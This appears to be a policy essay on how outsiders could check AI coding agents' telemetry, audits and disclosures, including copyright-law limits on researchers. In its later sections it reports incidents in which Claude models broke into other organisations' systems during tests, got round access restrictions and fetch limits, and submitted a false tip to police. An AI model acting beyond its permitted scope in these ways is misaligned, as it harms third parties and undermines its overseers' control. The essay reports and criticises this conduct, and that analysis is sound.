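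The companies whose conduct is visible mostly changed it after they were caught themselves. Customers can therefore expect a quick response once a company is exposed, but they can't count on a rival's scandal to prevent misconduct beforehand. Other developers may well have seen these scandals and quietly dropped similar plans, but nobody outside those companies would know.

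## Which rules of honesty could outsiders check?

If a rival's scandal doesn't keep a company honest, customers need a way to check the company before it has a scandal of its own. Whether they can depends on what the company promises. Customers can't check a promise to delete their code, because they can't see the company's servers, but anyone with an intercepting proxy can test a promise that the client sends nothing when a setting is off. Outsiders could check the eight rules below at least in part.

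| Rule | A failure it answers | An outsider's check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice outside the licence | Sears described its tracking deep in a long agreement | Install the program on a clean computer and read every screen |
| An opt-out that stops the sending | Grok Build uploaded repositories with its setting off | Record the traffic with the setting on, then off |
| A published list of destinations and data types | Cursor sent telemetry that it did not explain | Compare the list with a recording |
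| A local log of everything sent | ZCode made an archive that its owner could not open | Compare the log with a recording |
| An open-source client with a reproducible build | Honey's code recognised testers | Read the code, build the program and compare it with the company's download |
| A public record of server-side switches | xAI could turn uploads on or off without an update | Save the settings a client receives and look for any missing from the record |
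| Independent audits | Nobody could confirm that xAI deleted its copies | Read the full report, including what the auditor did not examine |
| Protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Carrier IQ threatened to sue the man who exposed it | Read the company's policies and watch how it treats people who rely on them |

### Notices and off switches

Sony BMG's licence shows why a notice should appear outside the licence. According to Mulligan and Perzanowski, its terms barred buyers from using the CD on an office computer, ended their rights if they filed for bankruptcy, and let the company use backdoors in the software to enforce its rights without notice. Few people would look for such terms before playing a CD. Under a notice rule, the company would have to state on the installation screen, in a few lines, what the program sends, to whom and why.

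A company could easily get around this rule with a vague notice. Vizio's menu, for example, mentioned "program offers and suggestions". A better check would measure what people understand. A consumer group could show the notice to a hundred ordinary users, ask what data they think leaves the computer, and compare their answers with a recording of the network traffic. The company would probably dispute the choice of users and the wording of the questions, but it would find a large gap between the answers and the traffic hard to explain.

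Off switches are simpler to test. The main risk is mistaking a setting like Grok Build's, which controls only how the company may use the data, for one that stops the data from being sent. Many AI developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what a customer sends. Arize points out that the code still goes to the developer, and that people with individual subscriptions mostly can't get this protection. OpenAI requires businesses to apply for it and excludes some services even after approving them. Recording the traffic can't show whether a developer keeps the data, so a rule that outsiders can check has to cover what is sent.

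A company could also call its telemetry essential and exempt it from the switch. Pye's method of blocking an address and seeing what breaks is a reasonable test of that claim if the telemetry has its own address.

### Lists and logs

A published list of destinations and data types is much like the one Microsoft eventually produced for Windows 10. A researcher who records something not on the list has found a violation without guessing at motives. A company can undermine the list with broad categories such as "diagnostic data", which could cover almost anything. It can also hide extra information in traffic the list already mentions, as Anthropic did with its marker.

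A local log would go further by keeping a readable copy of each message before the client encrypts it. Owners could then search for a password or a customer's name without setting up a proxy. But the same program writes the log and sends the data, so a dishonest client could leave data out of the log. Researchers would still have to compare the log with a recording of the network traffic occasionally, and a mismatch would be strong evidence of intent. Even with a complete log, hardly anyone would have noticed the marker's altered apostrophe.

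Logs are themselves a risk because other programs may be able to read them, as they could on HTC phones with Carrier IQ. A log of everything a coding agent sends would hold source code and sometimes passwords, so it would need to be encrypted with a key that the owner controls and deleted after a short time.

Existing tools only partly fill this gap. Arize offers a plugin that records sessions and tool calls in Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. This helps show what the model did, but the plugin might not record a separate upload by the client, such as Grok Build's, because that is not a tool call.

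### Reading the program

Publishing a client's source code does not prove that customers are running that code. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into the program that customers download. The company could publish clean source and ship something else. With a reproducible build, an outsider can rule this out:

1. The company publishes the source code and the exact versions of the tools it used to compile it.
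2. An outsider compiles the code with the same tools.
3. The outsider compares the result with the company's download. If the two are identical, down to the last byte, the published source is what customers are running.

Someone still has to read the published code. Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build and 950,933 in Codex, and used Claude Code to help him search Grok Build. A function that sends data can look harmless among that much code, particularly if it has a dull name. A full revision history would help readers see what changed in each release and when a function first appeared, but xAI left it out.

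Arize compares five agents and rates Codex as partly verifiable because its client is open source, but rates Cursor and GitHub's Copilot as not verifiable at all. The rating for Cursor and Copilot is too harsh, because Pye learned a good deal about both by recording their traffic. But Pye could not read much of Cursor's traffic, and source code would have explained it.

### Switches that nobody outside can see

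A reproducible build does not cover server-side switches. A public record would list every switch that affects what the client collects or sends, with its purpose, the date of each change and the share of users affected. For sensitive functions, the client could refuse any setting missing from the record. Browsers already do something similar with website certificates. Chrome, for example, rejects most new ones unless the issuer has entered them in public logs.

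Researchers in different countries could compare the settings their clients receive, which would make it harder for a company to single one of them out, as Honey did with its blacklist. But a coding agent also sends files in response to requests generated by the model, and those requests come from the company's servers too. A company could get a particular file by sending a request that looked like the model's, and the record would not show it because no setting had changed.

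Many switches never reach the client, so a recording can't reveal them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting disabled the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons. It applied to all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and it also disabled logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The public learned of this because Anthropic put it in its own risk report, and outsiders probably could not have found it themselves.

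### What an auditor adds

An auditor can examine the servers, the storage and the records of who opened what. Companies can make an audit less useful by choosing the auditor, narrowing the questions, tidying up beforehand or publishing only the favourable summary. Zhipu's two outside checks confirmed that a storage area was empty but did not establish whether anyone had used the code earlier. Readers can at least check which period an audit covered, what the auditor could see and who paid.

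Audits can also improve a company's own searches. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts from models with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

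The fourth incident was found through preparation for METR's review, though not by METR itself. But METR depended on Anthropic for the transcripts, so an outside reviewer could miss anything the company failed to collect or chose to leave out.

Some testers don't need the company's records. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5. On 4 August it reported that the model had taken actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, its normal practice at the time, so it was also disclosing a weakness in its own methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published 80 days later alongside an independent report, says this happened in nine of 43 runs.

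### Copyright law and the people who look

All these checks need people willing to carry them out, and in 2005 American law discouraged those people. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it illegal to get around technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and it restricts tools made for that purpose. Investigating what XCP did to a computer was likely to involve disabling part of the software, and anyone who released a program to remove it risked a legal claim over that program.

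Halderman and Felten had reason to take the legal risk seriously. In 2000 Felten and his colleagues accepted a music-industry group's challenge to break its digital watermark. They succeeded, and then received legal threats. Felten asked a court to declare the research lawful, and the case ended only after the record industry's trade association said it had no plan to sue. In 2003 SunnComm threatened Halderman over a paper on an earlier version of MediaMax, then backed down after public criticism.

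So in the weeks before the rootkit became public, both men split their time between studying Sony BMG's discs and discussing possible lawsuits with their lawyers and their university's general counsel. Mulligan and Perzanowski, who were among those lawyers, write that the delay "left millions at risk for weeks longer than necessary". They are probably right about MediaMax and the details of XCP, but F-Secure also knew about XCP and kept quiet for other reasons.

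The lawyers thought Halderman and Felten would probably have won in court. Section 1201 protects only technology that "effectively" controls access, and the music on these discs played freely on any Mac. Some courts also wanted a link between breaking the protection and infringing copyright. But winning would have been expensive. There was an exemption for security testing, but Congress seems to have written it with firewalls in mind. It was unclear whether the exemption covered a music CD or research meant to protect the general public.

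The Copyright Office later approved a temporary exemption for research on CDs with flawed copy protection. Such exemptions last three years. The Librarian of Congress adopts them on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office. The current set dates from October 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024) and includes an exemption for good-faith security research.

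That exemption looks safe for now. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The first comments on proposals for new or broader exemptions are due on 7 December 2026. Congress might change who makes these decisions. *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026) criticises a bill to reorganise the office, which the House passed in June 2026.

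In 2024, researchers who study AI asked the Copyright Office for a further exemption, to test whether AI systems are trustworthy, for example whether they produce biased or sexually explicit material. The office refused, although the government's telecommunications agency had supported an exemption. One of the office's officials, Suzy Wilson, said the proposal was "not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the ruling as partly favorable, because the office also clarified that common AI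 research methods do not violate section 1201.

The existing exemption leaves two gaps for coding agents. First, it covers security research, and a function like Anthropic's marker is not a security flaw. Recording your own computer's traffic probably breaks no copyright protection, but it is less certain that the same is true of taking apart a scrambled client. Second, the exemption covers getting around a protection but not distributing a tool that does it. Someone who found another XCP could therefore describe it more safely than they could help people remove it.

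The Register pointed to the other gap, which is that a researcher needs an account to study a coding agent, and the company can close that account. Developers could fix this themselves by promising not to sue or ban people who examine the client in good faith and publish what they find. A company might still get around its promise by closing a critic's account for supposed abuse, or by requiring approval before publication. Outsiders would learn fairly quickly whether it kept the promise, because researchers tend to publicise threats, as Eckhart did.

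Employees know things that recordings and source code can't show, such as why a function exists. At Volkswagen, engineers knew about the defeat device for years before one employee told regulators. A whistleblower protection rule would let staff report covert functions to a regulator despite any confidentiality agreement, and would forbid retaliation. Outsiders could read the standard contracts, but these wouldn't show whether a manager had punished someone with a poor review or a dull assignment. California's SB 53 protects some staff, but only when they report catastrophic risks.

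### Would disclosure ruin abuse detection?

Anthropic's marker illustrates a serious objection to most of these rules, which is that resellers and distillers can read the documentation too. If a company says that its client checks the computer's time zone, a reseller will tell customers to change that setting. Other resellers can then copy the workaround, so a check that took weeks to build could be useless within days.

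Some of the rules would help abusers more than others. A public record of switches would show abusers the day a new check began. With a local log, they could compare requests from two computers until they found the signal, and with an open-source client they could read the rule itself. These rules might also hurt honest customers, because a company that can't detect resellers quietly may demand identity documents or block whole regions.

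Security engineers often say that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works for encryption, since the owner can replace a key that leaks. But most fraud checks have no key and depend on the criminal not knowing which signs the company looks for.

A company can disclose that it checks for abuse, and what kind of data it uses, without publishing the rules it uses to detect it. AI developers already do this on their servers. Arize notes that Cursor may store prompts that its abuse classifiers flag, even in its "Privacy Mode", and that Anthropic keeps flagged content for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. Customers can therefore find out that the companies scan their prompts without abusers learning which words get a prompt flagged. The companies still run these classifiers, so they evidently think they work.

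The marker is a harder test than a classifier on a server because abusers can reverse-engineer a client. Suppose the release notes in April 2026 had said that Claude Code checks custom gateways and the computer's region settings for signs of resale, and sends Anthropic the result. A competent reseller could have sent the same request from two computers, one set to London and one to Shanghai. They would have noticed the slashes in the date within minutes, and could then have made the gateway rewrite the date in every request. The list of domains would have stayed secret until somebody decoded it.

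So the reply does not work for every secret check. A general notice would have made the marker useless sooner, at least against competent resellers, and any notice would defeat a check that works only while nobody suspects it exists. Anthropic might still have caught careless resellers for months. It could also have relied more on its servers, where it sees how much each account uses and when. It would have lost some information about who was behind a gateway, but its engineer's remark about stronger protections suggests that it could have managed without that information.

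A company could abuse this compromise by disclosing too little. The notice "We use device information to protect our services" technically discloses that the company runs a check and what kind of data it uses. A stricter standard is that someone who later discovers the check should recognise it from the notice. The company could also show an auditor the full written rule and publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. After retiring the check, the company would publish the rule so that anyone could confirm it matched the hash. The company might still have run a different rule, so the auditor would also need to inspect the software.

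### Honest models, and the software around them

AI developers have published demanding standards of honesty for their models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should almost never deceive anyone, and misleading statements count as deception even if they are technically true. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

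Under the constitution, Claude may also decline to reveal confidential instructions from a business that builds a product on it, but should not pretend that it has none. This is close to the compromise on abuse detection, in which a company withholds the rule but admits that there is one. Anthropic's silence about the marker might just meet that standard, since an engineer admitted the marker existed when people asked. Disguising the marker is harder to defend, because a sentence about the date that secretly carries a signal is meant to create a false impression.

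But both documents describe how models should behave and don't cover ordinary client code. An honest model can therefore mislead users about what that code does. If someone had asked Claude in May 2026 whether Claude Code was marking their requests, Claude would have had no way to tell what the apostrophe meant and could sincerely have answered no.

The companies make promises about their software in privacy policies, documentation and contracts with business customers, and consumer law can hold them to those promises. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each model, and its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a risk report every three to six months. These documents mainly cover what the models can do and how they behave, not what the client software sends.

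A developer could close much of this gap by publishing one sentence that promises its own software will meet the standard of honesty it sets for its models. Researchers could test the client software against that promise, and a regulator could treat a deliberate breach as deception.

### Anthropic's report on its own models

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed some behaviour that outsiders had almost no chance of finding. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems:

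- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on websites.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic meant this to happen, so it isn't covert behaviour in the sense used for the marker, but it does show how a developer reports bad news about its own product.

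In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and submitted a tip suggesting that it might know something about one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

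The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) states that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, alerted the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Most of that delay was in detection. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The nine days are easier to judge, because by then the company knew. European law normally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, though this was not such a breach. The 72 days look like poor monitoring rather than concealment, but it is still fair to criticise Anthropic for them, since it chose to let a model act on random live websites. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had announced a classifier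 that blocks models which unexpectedly get internet access, but this model was supposed to be on the web.

On 9 September the company had said that its search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious as the four break-ins. That may well be true, but readers could have taken it to mean that there were no other incidents, and a month later it became known that there were.

Anthropic said that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot test the company's judgement. The Philadelphia police, who did speak publicly, agreed that the effect was limited but thought the matter more serious than Anthropic had implied. A checkable rule could require developers to report, for each case, the dates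 when the model acted, when the company found out and when it told those affected, and to give the names to an auditor.

Anthropic stopped the automated process that had produced the tip and turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it could trust its monitoring. The government responded with a new requirement for AI developers to report incidents, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. When reporting is voluntary, a developer that searches its records and publishes the results can look worse than a competitor that never searched. A common requirement would remove that drawback.
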